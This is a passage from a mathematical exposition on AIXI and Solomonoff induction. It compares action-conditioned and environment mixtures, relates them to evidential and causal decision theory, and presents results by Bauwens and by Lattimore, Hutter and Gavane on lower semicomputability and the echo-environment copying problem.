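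Action-conditioned M uses hypotheses about whole histories. Each ν_i is now an ordinary lower semicomputable semimeasure, which gives probabilities to actions as well as percepts. After history h and action a, the forecast for percept e is M(hae)/M(ha). The denominator is never zero. Writing the numerator as a sum over hypotheses gives

M(hae)/M(ha) = Σ [w_i · ν_i(ha) / M(ha)] · ν_i(e | ha).

The expression in square brackets is the posterior weight of hypothesis i. (Wyeth and Hutter omit the prior weight w_i, but the posterior weights add up to 1 only if we include it.) Because ν_i(ha) includes the probability of the agent's latest action, a hypothesis that gave this action a higher probability than M did gains weight before the next percept arrives, and its predictions about the world then count for more in the forecast.

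Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the agent presses button L with probability 0.9 and the reward is always 1. Under the second, it presses L with probability 0.1 and the reward is always 0. If the agent presses L, the posterior weight of the first hypothesis is

0.5 · 0.9 / (0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1) = 0.9,

so the action-conditioned probability of a reward is 0.9. If the agent presses the other button, R, this probability is 0.1. A mixture of the same two environments with actions as inputs gives 0.5 in both cases.

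Neither hypothesis includes an effect of the buttons on the reward. The difference between 0.9 and 0.1 comes entirely from treating the choice of button as evidence about which hypothesis is true. This evidence accumulates. If the agent presses L ten times before it sees any reward, its own choices alone put the odds in favour of the first hypothesis at 9^10 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

### Joint AIXI and the evidential reading

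Wyeth and Hutter define joint AIXI by applying AIXI's planning rule to the forecasts M(hae)/M(ha), so the agent maximises expected reward under action-conditioned M. While planning, the agent replaces M's probabilities for its future actions with the actions it plans to take. M's predictions of the agent's actions therefore affect the plan only through the posterior weights.

An agent that plans in this way would press L in the example, even if this meant giving up a bonus. Suppose R adds 0.5 to the reward under both hypotheses. The expected reward under the action-conditioned forecasts is then 0.9 for L and 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 for R, so the agent presses L. Under the mixture with actions as inputs, it is 0.5 for L and 1.0 for R, so the agent presses R.

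Philosophers have a long-running dispute about whether to count one's own choice as evidence. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, and causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, formulate both for an agent whose environment has a hidden state s that may influence its actions as well as its percepts. For a single decision the two forecasts are

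evidential: P(e | a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)

causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s) · P(e | s, a).

The evidential and causal forecasts differ only in the weight of the hidden state. In the two-button example, the hidden state is which hypothesis is true, so the evidential forecasts are 0.9 and 0.1 and the causal forecasts are both 0.5.

Newcomb's problem shows that an agent may act differently depending on whether it takes its action as given or as evidence. The agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take just that box. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent initially thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty. The evidential values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and the causal values are $500,000 and $501,000.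 The evidential agent therefore takes only the closed box and usually gets $1,000,000.

The toxoplasmosis problem favours the causal agent. A parasite makes people fond of cats, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. The evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten because petting would be evidence that it is infected, so it misses a harmless pleasure. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by the reward it brings and conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

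Evidential decision theory has two versions when decisions are repeated, because an agent can condition on its next action alone or on its whole plan. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. If the agent conditions on its whole plan, its intention not to pet the kitten already counts as evidence of good health, so it skips the doctor. If it conditions only on its next action, it sees the doctor. Joint AIXI also conditions only on its next action, which Wyeth and Hutter call somewhat short-sighted.

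The causal theory is also ambiguous once there are earlier actions. Everitt and colleagues define it so that past actions count as evidence but the action the agent is considering does not. Meulemans and colleagues describe it as updating only on percepts, as the environment mixture does. To see the difference, suppose that in the example the first percept is blank under both hypotheses, the agent has already pressed L once, and the reward comes in the second cycle.

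| Rule | Probability of reward if the agent now presses L | Probability of reward if it now presses R |
|---|---|---|
| Actions are never evidence (environment mixture) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only past actions are evidence (causal rule of Everitt and colleagues) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Past and present actions are evidence (action-conditioned M) | 0.988 | 0.5 |

The strongest case for treating actions as evidence involves other agents that reason the way the agent does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the other player cooperates with probability p whatever the agent does, the agent can expect 1 + 2p from defecting and 2p from cooperating, so defecting is better by 1. Against an exact copy of the agent, the two moves always match, so the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Meulemans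 and colleagues argue that such similarities are common, because agents often share an origin or arrive at the same solution to a problem. A predictor that does not treat an agent's own choice as evidence about its copy would then give worse forecasts.

### Why the policy cancels

The environment mixture has a convergence guarantee that does not depend on the agent's policy. Let μ be the true environment, with weight w in the mixture, and let π be any policy, computable or not. The true probability of a history is the product of π's probabilities for the actions, multiplied by μ(e1...et ‖ a1...at). Replacing μ by the mixture and keeping the same π gives a second law over histories. The ratio of the second law to the first is

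[π's factors · ξ^AI(e1...et ‖ a1...at)] / [π's factors · μ(e1...et ‖ a1...at)] = ξ^AI(e1...et ‖ a1...at) / μ(e1...et ‖ a1...at) ≥ w.

The policy's factors cancel, so the second law dominates the first with the constant w for any policy π, including AIXI's own. The total expected excess log-loss is then at most ln(1/w), as in Solomonoff's theorem. Both laws give the actions the same probabilities, so all of this loss comes from the percept forecasts.

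Veness and colleagues prove that, for every fixed sequence of actions, the expected squared differences between the mixture's percept probabilities and the true ones sum over all cycles to at most K(μ) · ln 2. The same calculation with π's factors on both sides covers agents that react to what they perceive. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in this argument. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, the two laws also merge, so the forecasts converge for the whole future under π as well as for the next percept.

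If the environment is deterministic, the proof needs no expectations. As for M on a computable sequence, the summed error is at most the total log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the product of the forecasts. That product is

ξ^AI(e1 ‖ a1) · [ξ^AI(e1 e2 ‖ a1 a2) / ξ^AI(e1 ‖ a1)] · [ξ^AI(e1 e2 e3 ‖ a1 a2 a3) / ξ^AI(e1 e2 ‖ a1 a2)] · ...

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, because a new action leaves the value of a chronological semimeasure unchanged. Only ξ^AI(e1...en ‖ a1...an) remains, and by dominance it is at least w. The summed error over the infinite future is therefore at most ln(1/w), which is k · ln 2 plus a constant for an environment with a k-bit program. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove this bound for a program that labels inputs, for every sequence of inputs.

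For example, suppose a mixture gives weight 1/4 to the echo environment, which is the true one, and weight 3/4 to an environment that returns coin flips. Its forecasts for the correct percept are then the same as for the sequence of ones in the background section, with a total error of about 1.19. This holds whether the agent always presses 1, tosses coins to choose its actions, or has actions that encode the answers to halting questions.

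The cancellation fails for action-conditioned M. One forecast has the numerator M(hae), and the next has the denominator M(hae a'), where a' is the next action. These terms differ by a factor of M's probability for a', so they do not cancel. The product of the percept forecasts is therefore M's probability for the whole history divided by the product of its action forecasts. If the policy and the environment are both computable, some hypothesis fits the whole history and Solomonoff's theorem applies, but the bound grows with the length of the policy's description as well as the environment's. If no hypothesis fits the actions, dominance gives no useful bound.

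The guarantee for the environment mixture still requires a good hypothesis about the environment, though the theorem of Veness and colleagues allows for an imperfect one. If a hypothesis ρ has weight w_ρ, the summed squared error over n cycles is at most ln(1/w_ρ) plus the amount by which ρ's expected log-loss exceeds the true environment's. If that excess grows more slowly than n, the average squared error tends to zero. But an environment that contains another AIXI may have no good approximation in the class. Meulemans and colleagues point out that such an environment is not lower semicomputable, so the convergence theorem does not apply to it.

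### What the guarantee leaves out

The environment mixture can forecast next week's percepts for any given sequence of actions, but it cannot predict which sequence the agent will choose. The proof above uses the agent's true policy π to complete the probability distribution over histories, but the mixture learns nothing about π.

The guarantee also covers only the actions the agent takes. If two environments differ only in what the right button does, the ratio of their weights never changes for an agent that always presses left, like the one in the background section. Hutter notes that to choose as well as an agent that knows μ, AIXI also needs accurate forecasts for the actions it doesn't take, and that convergence along the actual history does not provide them.

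An agent can therefore predict well while making a long run of bad choices. In one of Hutter's examples, one action gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. Suppose there are 1,024 actions, equally likely to be the right one, and the agent finds it last. It fails 1,023 times. The mixture gave success a probability of 1/1024 before the first failure, 1/1023 before the second, and so on up to 1/2 before the last. These probabilities are its prediction errors, and they add up to only 6.5, just under the bound of ln 1024, or 6.9.

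Unusual actions are a further problem for action-conditioned M, because a surprising action shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave it a high probability. Suppose that one hypothesis has a weight of 0.999, gives R a probability of 1 in 10,000 and predicts a reward after it. Another has a weight of 0.001, predicts that the agent will press R now, and predicts no reward. If the agent presses R, the weights become proportional to 0.0000999 and 0.001, so the probability of a reward is about 0.09. If the action were not treated as evidence, the probability would be 0.999. An agent that plans with these forecasts might never try R, and so never learn whether it brings a reward.

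### Priors that separate the agent from its world

The two predictors agree if the prior treats the policy and the environment as independent. Suppose each joint hypothesis is a pair of a policy π and an environment ν, with prior weight w_π · w_ν. The mixture of all pairs then splits into two factors:

Σ w_π · w_ν · π(a1...at ‖ e1...e(t−1)) · ν(e1...et ‖ a1...at) = [Σ w_π · π(a1...at ‖ e1...e(t−1))] · [Σ w_ν · ν(e1...et ‖ a1...at)].

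When we condition on an action, the first factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving a mixture of environments that takes actions as inputs. In the two-button example, an independent prior gives weight 1/4 to each of the four combinations of a policy and a reward. Pressing L then makes one policy more likely than the other but leaves the probability of a reward at 0.5.

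Meulemans and colleagues prove that the two predictors are exactly equal when both give the environments the same weights and every hypothesis assigns every history a positive probability. Wyeth and Hutter show that for universal mixtures, equality holds only up to a constant factor, because the weights may differ. This factor applies to the probability of a whole percept sequence, so the predictors' total log-losses differ by a bounded amount, but their individual forecasts can still differ.

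M's prior is not independent, because one short program can describe both an agent and its world. Suppose the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and the environment contains a copy of the agent. An independent prior requires two descriptions of the policy, while a joint hypothesis can describe it once and use it twice. The independent prior therefore needs about 1,000 more bits, which raises its bound on total log-loss by the same amount. Meulemans and colleagues caution that such bounds can be loose, and that a dependent prior and its independent counterpart sometimes give identical predictions. They also prove that if the true hypothesis is drawn from the joint prior, the joint mixture's expected loss is never higher than the independent mixture's.

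M also contains joint hypotheses that no pair of lower semicomputable parts can match. In *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits*, Bauwens (2013) considers binary sequences whose odd and even positions can stand for actions and percepts. He proves that for any lower semicomputable predictor of the actions and any lower semicomputable predictor of the percepts, some lower semicomputable joint hypothesis gives some history at least (4/3)^n times the product of their probabilities after n cycles. This factor exceeds three trillion after 100 cycles. A computable joint hypothesis always splits into computable parts, so the gap comes only from hypotheses that we can approximate from below but cannot compute.

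### A third mixture

Wyeth and Hutter describe a third mixture, which they consider arguably more natural than action-conditioned M. It keeps the percept forecasts ν_i(e | ha) of each joint hypothesis ν_i in M and discards the hypothesis's probabilities for actions. The product of each hypothesis's forecasts along a history is a chronological semimeasure (with some convention for actions to which ν_i gives probability zero). The mixture is the sum of these semimeasures with the prior weights w_i. Its posterior weights depend only on how well each hypothesis has predicted the percepts.

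This third mixture dominates both of the other predictors. It dominates action-conditioned M because M is one of its own hypotheses, so M's percept forecasts enter the sum with a positive weight. It dominates the environment mixture because pairing that mixture with a coin-tossing policy gives a lower semicomputable joint hypothesis, and discarding the action probabilities of this hypothesis leaves the environment mixture. The third mixture therefore has the same guarantee as the environment mixture for every policy, but with a larger constant. Its total log-loss on percepts exceeds that of action-conditioned M by at most a constant.

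The third mixture also gives evidential forecasts some weight. In the example with two buttons, give weight 1/3 each to the two original hypotheses and to a third hypothesis that is their even mixture. The probability of a reward is (1 + 0 + 0.9)/3, or 0.63, if the agent presses L, and (1 + 0 + 0.1)/3, or 0.37, if it presses R. If the agent presses L and gets the reward, the three weights become proportional to 1, 0 and 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter remark that the mixture seems to include both evidential and causal reasoning but updates their weights by causal standards.

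The third mixture would be more useful if it were lower semicomputable, like the environment mixture, but its terms contain ratios, which a program cannot always approximate from below. Bauwens's theorem implies that the mixture is not lower semicomputable, at least when actions and percepts are single bits. If it were, we could use it unchanged to predict the percepts of a history. We could also put an extra 0 in front of the history, which moves every action into a percept position, and use the same mixture to predict the actions.

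Both predictors would be lower semicomputable. For any joint hypothesis P, the first would dominate P's percept forecasts, and the second would dominate P's action forecasts because the version of P that begins with an extra 0 is also one of the hypotheses. Their product would then give every history at least a fixed fraction of P's probability. Bauwens proves that no such product can do this for every P.

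The argument uses only the fact that the third mixture dominates the percept forecasts of every joint hypothesis, so it shows that no lower semicomputable predictor can dominate them all. In particular, the environment mixture does not dominate the third mixture, and on some histories the environment mixture's total log-loss exceeds the third mixture's by an unbounded amount. The third mixture is still limit computable, because each of its forecasts is a ratio of quantities that a program can approximate.

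## Why conditioning on actions can destroy lower semicomputability

If a program can approximate two non-negative quantities from below, it can also approximate their sum and product from below, but not always their quotient. Conditioning on an action means dividing by the action's probability. A lower semicomputable joint law can therefore yield a percept predictor that no program can approximate from below.

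### Ratios of rising estimates

Suppose a program approximates M's probabilities after a history h and the action L, where the next percept is either a reward or a blank. If we ignore programs that stop printing at this point, its estimates might develop as follows.

| Stage | h, L, reward | h, L, blank | h, L in total | Forecast of a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
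| 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Someone who stops at the second stage cannot treat 0.75 as a lower bound on the forecast.

No other method can approximate these forecasts from below either, because the earlier argument with runs of ones also applies to percepts if we fix every action at 0.

Leike and Hutter use the echo environment to give a different proof, which shows that M's action forecasts are not lower semicomputable. Suppose a program could approximate these forecasts from below, and take the hypothesis that the agent draws its actions from them and the environment echoes each action. This hypothesis gives an echo history a probability equal to the product of the action forecasts, so it would be lower semicomputable and M would dominate it. M's probability for the same history is that product multiplied by M's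 percept forecasts. The product of the percept forecasts would therefore stay above some positive constant on every echo history. This contradicts a theorem that Leike and Hutter cite, which implies that the product of the percept forecasts falls to zero on some echo histories.

We can also see the problem by asking what kind of machine could sample from a law. In *On-line probability, complexity and randomness*, Chernov, Shen and colleagues prove that every lower semicomputable environment is the output law of some machine that alternately reads an input and prints an output, keeping its memory and earlier random bits throughout. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) consider a machine that restarts at every step with only the history and new random bits. Such a machine can sample from a law exactly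 when the law's individual forecasts are lower semicomputable.

A machine that starts afresh could try to use rejection sampling to imitate one with a memory. It would simulate the other machine from the beginning, discard any run that did not reproduce the history, and repeat until one matched. This works if every run eventually prints enough symbols to compare with the history. If a run stops printing before then, the first machine waits forever, because it cannot distinguish a stuck run from a slow one.

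The distinction affects which environments a learner considers. Meulemans and colleagues call an environment lower semicomputable only if its individual forecasts are. The environment mixture includes every environment whose products of forecasts along histories are lower semicomputable. An environment that ignores the actions and draws its percepts from M therefore belongs to the mixture but does not meet Meulemans and colleagues' stricter definition.

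The product of M's forecasts for all the symbols is lower semicomputable, but the product of its percept forecasts alone is that product divided by the action probabilities. Whether this matters depends on whether a joint law can be split into two lower semicomputable parts.

### The two-bit game

Bauwens studies this question for binary sequences, with actions at the odd positions and percepts at the even ones. An odd online semimeasure Q_odd gives probabilities only to the symbols at odd positions. When the next position is odd, it satisfies

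Q_odd(x0) + Q_odd(x1) ≤ Q_odd(x),

and when the next position is even, Q_odd(x0) = Q_odd(x1) = Q_odd(x). An even online semimeasure Q_ev does the reverse. Each may use all earlier symbols in its forecasts, including the ones it does not predict. Q_odd is thus a policy and Q_ev an environment, and their product is a joint law.

Every computable joint law P is exactly the product of a computable Q_odd and a computable Q_ev. If P has no zero probabilities, multiplying its forecasts at the odd positions gives Q_odd, and multiplying those at the even positions gives Q_ev.

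A two-player game shows what goes wrong for lower semicomputable laws. Alice builds a joint law P on the four two-bit strings, and Bob builds Q_odd and Q_ev. Both may raise their values at any time but never lower them, as in an approximation from below. The values of P may sum to at most 3/4. Bob wins if the product Q_odd · Q_ev ends up above P on all four strings, and otherwise Alice wins.

Alice starts with P(00) = 1/4 and waits. To get the product above 1/4, Bob has to raise at least one of Q_odd(0) and Q_ev(00) above 1/2. Alice's second move depends on which he raises first.

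| What Bob does | Alice's second move | Why Bob loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raises neither above 1/2 | none | his product for 00 is at most 1/4 |
| Raises Q_odd(0) above 1/2 | P(11) = 1/2 | Q_odd(1) must stay below 1/2 |
| Raises Q_ev(00) above 1/2 | P(01) = 1/2 | Q_ev(01) must stay below 1/2 |

Bob would win if Alice had to announce her final law in advance. Against P(00) = 1/4 and P(11) = 1/2, he could set Q_odd(0) = 1/3 and Q_odd(1) = 2/3 and have the environment return 0 after 0 and 1 after 1 with certainty, which gives products of 1/3 and 2/3. Against P(00) = 1/4 and P(01) = 1/2, he could get the same products by setting Q_odd(0) = 1 and having the environment return 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. He loses because he has to decide whether the policy or the environment should account for 00 before he knows whether the other string will be 11 or 01.

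Alice used only 3/4 of the available probability, so she can multiply all her values by 4/3. On the string where she wins, Bob's product is then at most 3/4 of P. Bauwens repeats this construction after every pair of symbols to prove the exponential gap mentioned in the previous section. For any lower semicomputable Q_odd and Q_ev, there are a lower semicomputable semimeasure P and an infinite sequence ω such that, for every n,

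Q_odd(ω1...ω2n) · Q_ev(ω1...ω2n) ≤ (3/4)^n · P(ω1...ω2n).

The law P in this theorem depends on Bob's pair, but even the strongest pair fails. Chernov and colleagues prove that among the lower semicomputable online semimeasures of each kind, one dominates all the others. For percepts, the dominant one is the environment mixture, up to a constant factor. If Bob uses the dominant pair, some law P still beats it by a factor of (4/3)^n. M dominates P, so on some sequence M exceeds the product of the best policy mixture and the best environment mixture by a factor that grows exponentially.

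### What it costs to describe two speakers

Bauwens also states these results in terms of program length. The Kolmogorov complexity C(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The even online complexity C_ev(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x2 given x1, x4 given x1x2x3, and so on. The odd online complexity C_odd(x) is defined the same way for the symbols in odd positions.

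The string x is like the script of a play in which two actors alternate lines. Each actor needs to know only their own lines and can use everything said so far as a cue. For random variables, Shannon's chain rule makes the information in the two parts add up exactly to the information in the whole, so we might expect the two parts of the script to contain about as much information as the whole script. At worst, each actor memorises the whole script, so C_odd + C_ev is at most 2C plus a constant.

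This worst case can nearly occur. Bauwens proves that for every ε > 0 there is an infinite sequence on which, from some length onward, C_odd and C_ev are each greater than (1 − ε) · C. If the sequence is split among more than two speakers, the complexity of each speaker's part may also be close to C.

The proof uses the same game with a much smaller first move. Alice puts a tiny probability δ on 00. To keep each speaker's code length well below that of the whole sequence, Bob has to raise Q_odd(0) or Q_ev(00) above δ^(1−ε), which equals 4δ for the chosen δ. Alice then puts probability 1 − 2δ on a string that depends on the other alternative, for which Bob has too little probability left. For ε = 0.1, δ is 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

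The original game, with a first move of 1/4, gives a smaller ratio but a larger absolute excess. On a suitable sequence, C_odd + C_ev exceeds C by at least ½ · log₂(4/3), or about 0.21, bits per symbol, apart from a logarithmic term. This is about 207 bits for a dialogue of 1,000 symbols. A better strategy for Alice raises this lower bound to about 0.29 bits per symbol. Bauwens also proves that the excess always stays below some fixed rate smaller than half a bit per symbol, but the exact maximum is unknown.

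Swapping the two symbols in each pair removes almost all of the excess. In the sequence ω2 ω1 ω4 ω3 ..., describing the first speaker's symbols takes C bits plus a logarithmic term, and describing the second speaker's takes only a constant number of bits. This is because the second symbol of a pair is 1 exactly when Alice made a second move in the game. If it is 0, the pair is 00. If it is 1, a program can find the first symbol by rerunning the game to check which of Bob's values passed the threshold first. Knowing only the first symbol does not help in the same way, because if it is 0, the pair may be 00 or 01, and a program that waits for Alice's second move may wait forever.

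Muchnik's paradox is a related result in the theory of randomness. Suppose two referees toss a coin on alternate days. Under Per Martin-Löf's definition, the results are random if no betting strategy with lower semicomputable capital can win unlimited money on them. Muchnik (2008), in *Algorithmic randomness and splitting of supermartingales*, constructs a non-random sequence on which every such strategy fails if it bets only on one referee's tosses, even though it sees all earlier tosses by both. The paradox disappears if the strategies have to be computable, because we can then split any strategy into two, one for each referee, whose gains multiply to give the gain of the original. If the original wins unlimited money, at least one of the two does too. Barmpalias and Liu (2022), in *Aspects of Muchnik's paradox in restricted betting*, show that such a sequence cannot be too predictable,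 because the shortest program for its first n symbols needs at least about n/2 bits for large n. They also construct an example for which about 0.79n bits are enough.

### Limiting the memory

The excess could come from the speakers taking turns or from the lack of computability. *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive* (Bauwens and Marchenko, 2025) separates these explanations by limiting how much memory the programs may use. Let C^s(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x using at most s cells of memory. Bauwens and Marchenko prove that if each speaker may use about 6n additional cells for a dialogue x of n symbols, then the two speakers' programs together are longer than C^s(x) by at most a constant times (log s + log n).

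The proof works because a memory limit makes complexity computable. A machine with limited memory has only finitely many configurations, so we can determine whether it halts or loops forever. For any string y, we can therefore count the n-symbol strings that begin with y and have a program shorter than k bits that runs within the memory limit. Dividing these counts by 2^k gives a computable semimeasure, which splits exactly into an odd and an even part. Bauwens and Marchenko convert the two parts into programs for the two speakers.

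The large excess arises because the joint law is not computable. The speakers still alternate, so alternation alone does not cause it. The term log s explains how both theorems can be true. On the sequences from the original game, the excess grows linearly in n, so log s must grow at least linearly too. The shortest programs for these dialogues therefore need memory at least exponential in n.

Limiting time instead of memory probably would not restore additivity. Bauwens and Marchenko note that a theorem of the same kind for time limits would contradict the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and on which much of cryptography depends. In Bauwens's example, one speaker names two large primes and another answers with their product. If the first speaker gave the product instead, the second would have to find the primes, which is much harder.

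### Which half fails

Wyeth and Hutter point out a gap in what these facts show about agents. It is easy to prove that the forecasts of a lower semicomputable joint law need not be lower semicomputable. But they write that it seems harder to find a clean example in which the product of the percept forecasts alone (the law's percept half) also fails to be lower semicomputable.

M is, up to a constant, the product of its action half and its percept half. Bauwens's theorem implies that at least one of these halves is not lower semicomputable, though it does not determine which. If both were, the theorem would provide a law P that exceeds M by a factor of (4/3)^n on some sequence, which is impossible because M dominates every such P.

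This is enough to prove that an example exists. If M's percept half is not lower semicomputable, M is the example. If its action half is not, we can shift the history by one position, as in the argument about the third mixture, but with a coin toss added at the front. The new law's percept half is then M's action half, apart from a factor for any symbols the shift leaves unmatched at the end.

The halting problem gives an example. In each cycle the agent either waits or asks, and the percept after waiting is always 0. The joint law ν gives probability ¼ · 2^(−n) to the history in which the agent first asks in cycle n and receives the percept 0. If program n halts, ν also gives probability ¾ · 2^(−n) to the history in which the agent first asks in cycle n and receives the percept 1. The agent waits through the first n cycles with probability 2^(−n). A program can approximate these probabilities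 from below by running program n and adding the ¾ · 2^(−n) if it halts.

Once the agent asks in cycle n, the percept 0 has conditional probability 1 if program n runs forever and 1/4 if it halts. All earlier percepts had conditional probability 1, so the percept half's value for this history is also 1 or 1/4. If a program could approximate it from below, a lower bound above 1/4 would prove that program n never halts, and we could solve the halting problem. (Mixing ν with a fair coin removes the histories of probability zero without affecting the argument.)

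The joint law ν avoids this problem because it gives the action "ask" less probability when program n runs forever. Dividing by the action's probability cancels this reduction and raises the forecast for the percept 0 from 1/4 to 1. To approximate that forecast from below, a program would have to determine that the missing probability will never be added.

ν's percept half therefore matches no environment in the environment mixture. The mixture might still have predicted almost as well, since a coin-tossing environment gives the percept 0 probability 1/2. But the argument about the third mixture implies that the environment mixture cannot match every joint hypothesis within a constant factor, and a one-sided version of Bauwens's game produces an explicit counterexample.

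In this version every action is 0. In cycle n, Alice puts a quarter of P's current probability on the percept 0. If the environment mixture's value for the percepts so far followed by 0 rises above 2^(−n), she puts the remaining three quarters on the percept 1. In one possible history, the percept is 1 whenever Alice makes this second move and 0 otherwise. The mixture's value for that history is at most 2^(−n) after n cycles. P's percept forecasts along it are each 1 or 3/4, so their product is at least (3/4)^n. This product is at least (3/2)^n times the mixture's value, a factor that exceeds 3,000 after 20 cycles.

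M gives this hypothesis a fixed positive weight because P is lower semicomputable. So a simple joint hypothesis can make percept forecasts that no environment in the mixture approximates on every history. The mixture's guarantee for lower semicomputable environments still holds, and computable joint laws that give every history positive probability are unaffected, because their percept halves are computable environments and belong to the mixture.

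M's own percept half is known not to be lower semicomputable for some universal mixtures, though the question is open for others. We can construct such a mixture by giving nearly all the weight to a version of ν in which the probability of asking in cycle n falls as slowly as 2^(−K(n)). The percept half of the whole mixture then stays close to 1 if program n runs forever and close to 1/4 if it halts. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture, without proof, that the environment mixture does not dominate action-conditioned M. The conjecture would be false for any universal mixture whose percept half is lower semicomputable, because that half would be one of the environments in the environment mixture, which would then dominate it.

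## When actions are arbitrary and the response is simple

M's percept forecasts can be accurate even when they are impossible to approximate from below. A fair test of their accuracy combines actions that follow no computable rule with an environment so simple that any reasonable learner should master it. The echo environment, which returns each action as the percept, is about as simple as an environment can be.

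### The copying test

Suppose actions and percepts are single bits, and each percept repeats the action before it. If the actions are 0 1 1 0 1, the history is 00 11 11 00 11. The odd bits are the actions, which may be anything, and the even bits are the percepts. The question is whether M's probability for the correct even bit always converges to 1.

Marcus Hutter asked this as Problem 2.9 of his 2005 book. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists it again and remarks that every child would soon notice the copying and predict the even bits perfectly. A child can test the rule for the even bits without a theory of the odd ones. M's hypotheses assign probabilities to the whole sequence, so each hypothesis's weight depends on how well it predicts both the odd and the even bits.

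The 2009 list also contains the idea behind joint AIXI, although Hutter did not connect it with the copying problem there.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) answered the question in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, after experts had failed to for six years, and they give a practical reason to care about it. Suppose a program sees images of characters and must predict each character's code after seeing its image. A fairly simple rule probably links images to codes, and a good learner should find it even though we have no reason to think that a simple or even computable law generates the images.

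If the actions follow a computable law, the history does too, so M passes the test. The difficult actions have some structure, but no hypothesis fully captures it.

Structure in the actions can harm prediction of the copies. Suppose one hypothesis treats the actions as coin tosses and predicts the copies perfectly, so it gives each cycle a probability of 0.5. A second hypothesis gives each actual action and each copy a probability of 0.9, so it gives each cycle 0.81. After 100 cycles, the odds have shifted by a factor of about 10^21 in favour of the second hypothesis, even though it is worse at predicting the copies.

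If the second hypothesis is computable, this does no lasting harm. We can combine its action forecasts with perfect copying to get another computable hypothesis, which gives each cycle probability 0.9 and eventually outweighs the others. But if the second hypothesis is only lower semicomputable, its action forecasts alone may not be lower semicomputable, so M may not include the combined hypothesis.

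### A string with no likely continuation

Lattimore and colleagues prove that M can fail the test. They start with a single sequence, without any copying, and look for places where M gives almost all its probability to the sequence ending there.

The algorithm takes a number n and starts with the empty string z. It approximates M from below. As soon as its estimate of M(z0) or M(z1) exceeds 2^(−n), it adds the other bit to z and continues with the longer z. For n = 3, the threshold is 1/8, and the process might go as follows.

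| What the approximation finds | New z | What the process leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 has probability above 1/8 | 1 | all strings that begin with 0 |
| 11 has probability above 1/8 | 10 | all strings that begin with 11 |
| 100 has probability above 1/8 | 101 | all strings that begin with 100 |
| neither 1010 nor 1011 ever exceeds 1/8 | still 101 | nothing more |

Each extension leaves behind a set of strings with probability above 2^(−n). These sets do not overlap, so there are fewer than 2^n extensions. After the last extension, z0 and z1 each have probability at most 2^(−n).

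The string z is much more probable, because a program can carry out this process and print the bits of z as it chooses them. The program needs only n, which takes about 2 · log₂ n bits to encode, so M(z) is at least a constant times 1/n². For n = 100, M(z) is at least a constant times 1/10,000, while z0 and z1 together have probability at most 2^(−99). Up to a constant factor, the probability that any further symbol follows z is therefore less than 2 · 10^(−26).

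The program that prints z never halts, because it keeps checking whether another estimate will pass the threshold and none does. Every program that prints z followed by another symbol is at least 100 bits long, since a shorter one would alone give that continuation a probability above 2^(−100). So almost all of M's probability for z comes from programs that print nothing after z.

### Joining the strings and doubling every bit

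One such string produces only one bad forecast. To get infinitely many, Lattimore and colleagues join strings z¹, z², z³ and so on, made with larger and larger values of n. The earlier strings could affect the forecast at the end of a later one, so the proof needs a limit on this effect. For any strings x and y, up to constant factors,

2^(−K(x)) · M(y) ≤ M(xy) ≤ 2^(K(length of x)) · M(y),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts. The lower bound holds because we can put a program that prints x in front of any program that prints y. For the upper bound, we take a program that prints xy and delete the beginning of its output, for which we need to know only the length of x.

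Placing x in front of z can therefore raise the probability of a continuation by a factor of at most 2^(K(x) + K(length of x)), up to a constant. If K(x) is 1,000 and the length of x takes 20 bits to describe, the factor is at most 2^1020. If we make the next string with n = 1,100, the probability that it continues is about 2^(−1079) without x in front and at most about 2^(−59) with it, up to constants.

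The result is an infinite sequence ω along which M's probability that another symbol follows comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, even though another symbol always does follow. The sequence cannot be computable, because M's forecasts converge on every computable sequence.

Now let the symbols of ω be the agent's actions in the echo environment, so each symbol appears twice in the history. We need to show that M also assigns substantial probability to the history ending between an action and its copy.

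A machine can run any given program and print each symbol of its output twice, waiting to print the second copy until the program produces its next symbol. If the program prints the first n actions and then stops, the machine prints the history up to the nth action and stops without copying that action. This machine has a fixed description, so M includes its behaviour with a fixed positive weight. Another simple machine deletes the copies from a history, so M's probability for the history up to the nth action is at most a constant times M(ω1...ωn).

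Together, these facts show that M's probability of a stop just before the nth copy is at least a fixed fraction of its probability of a stop after ω1...ωn in the original sequence. This second probability comes close to 1 infinitely often. So for some constant c > 0, M's probability for the correct copy is below 1 − c infinitely often and therefore does not converge to 1.

### Where the missing probability goes

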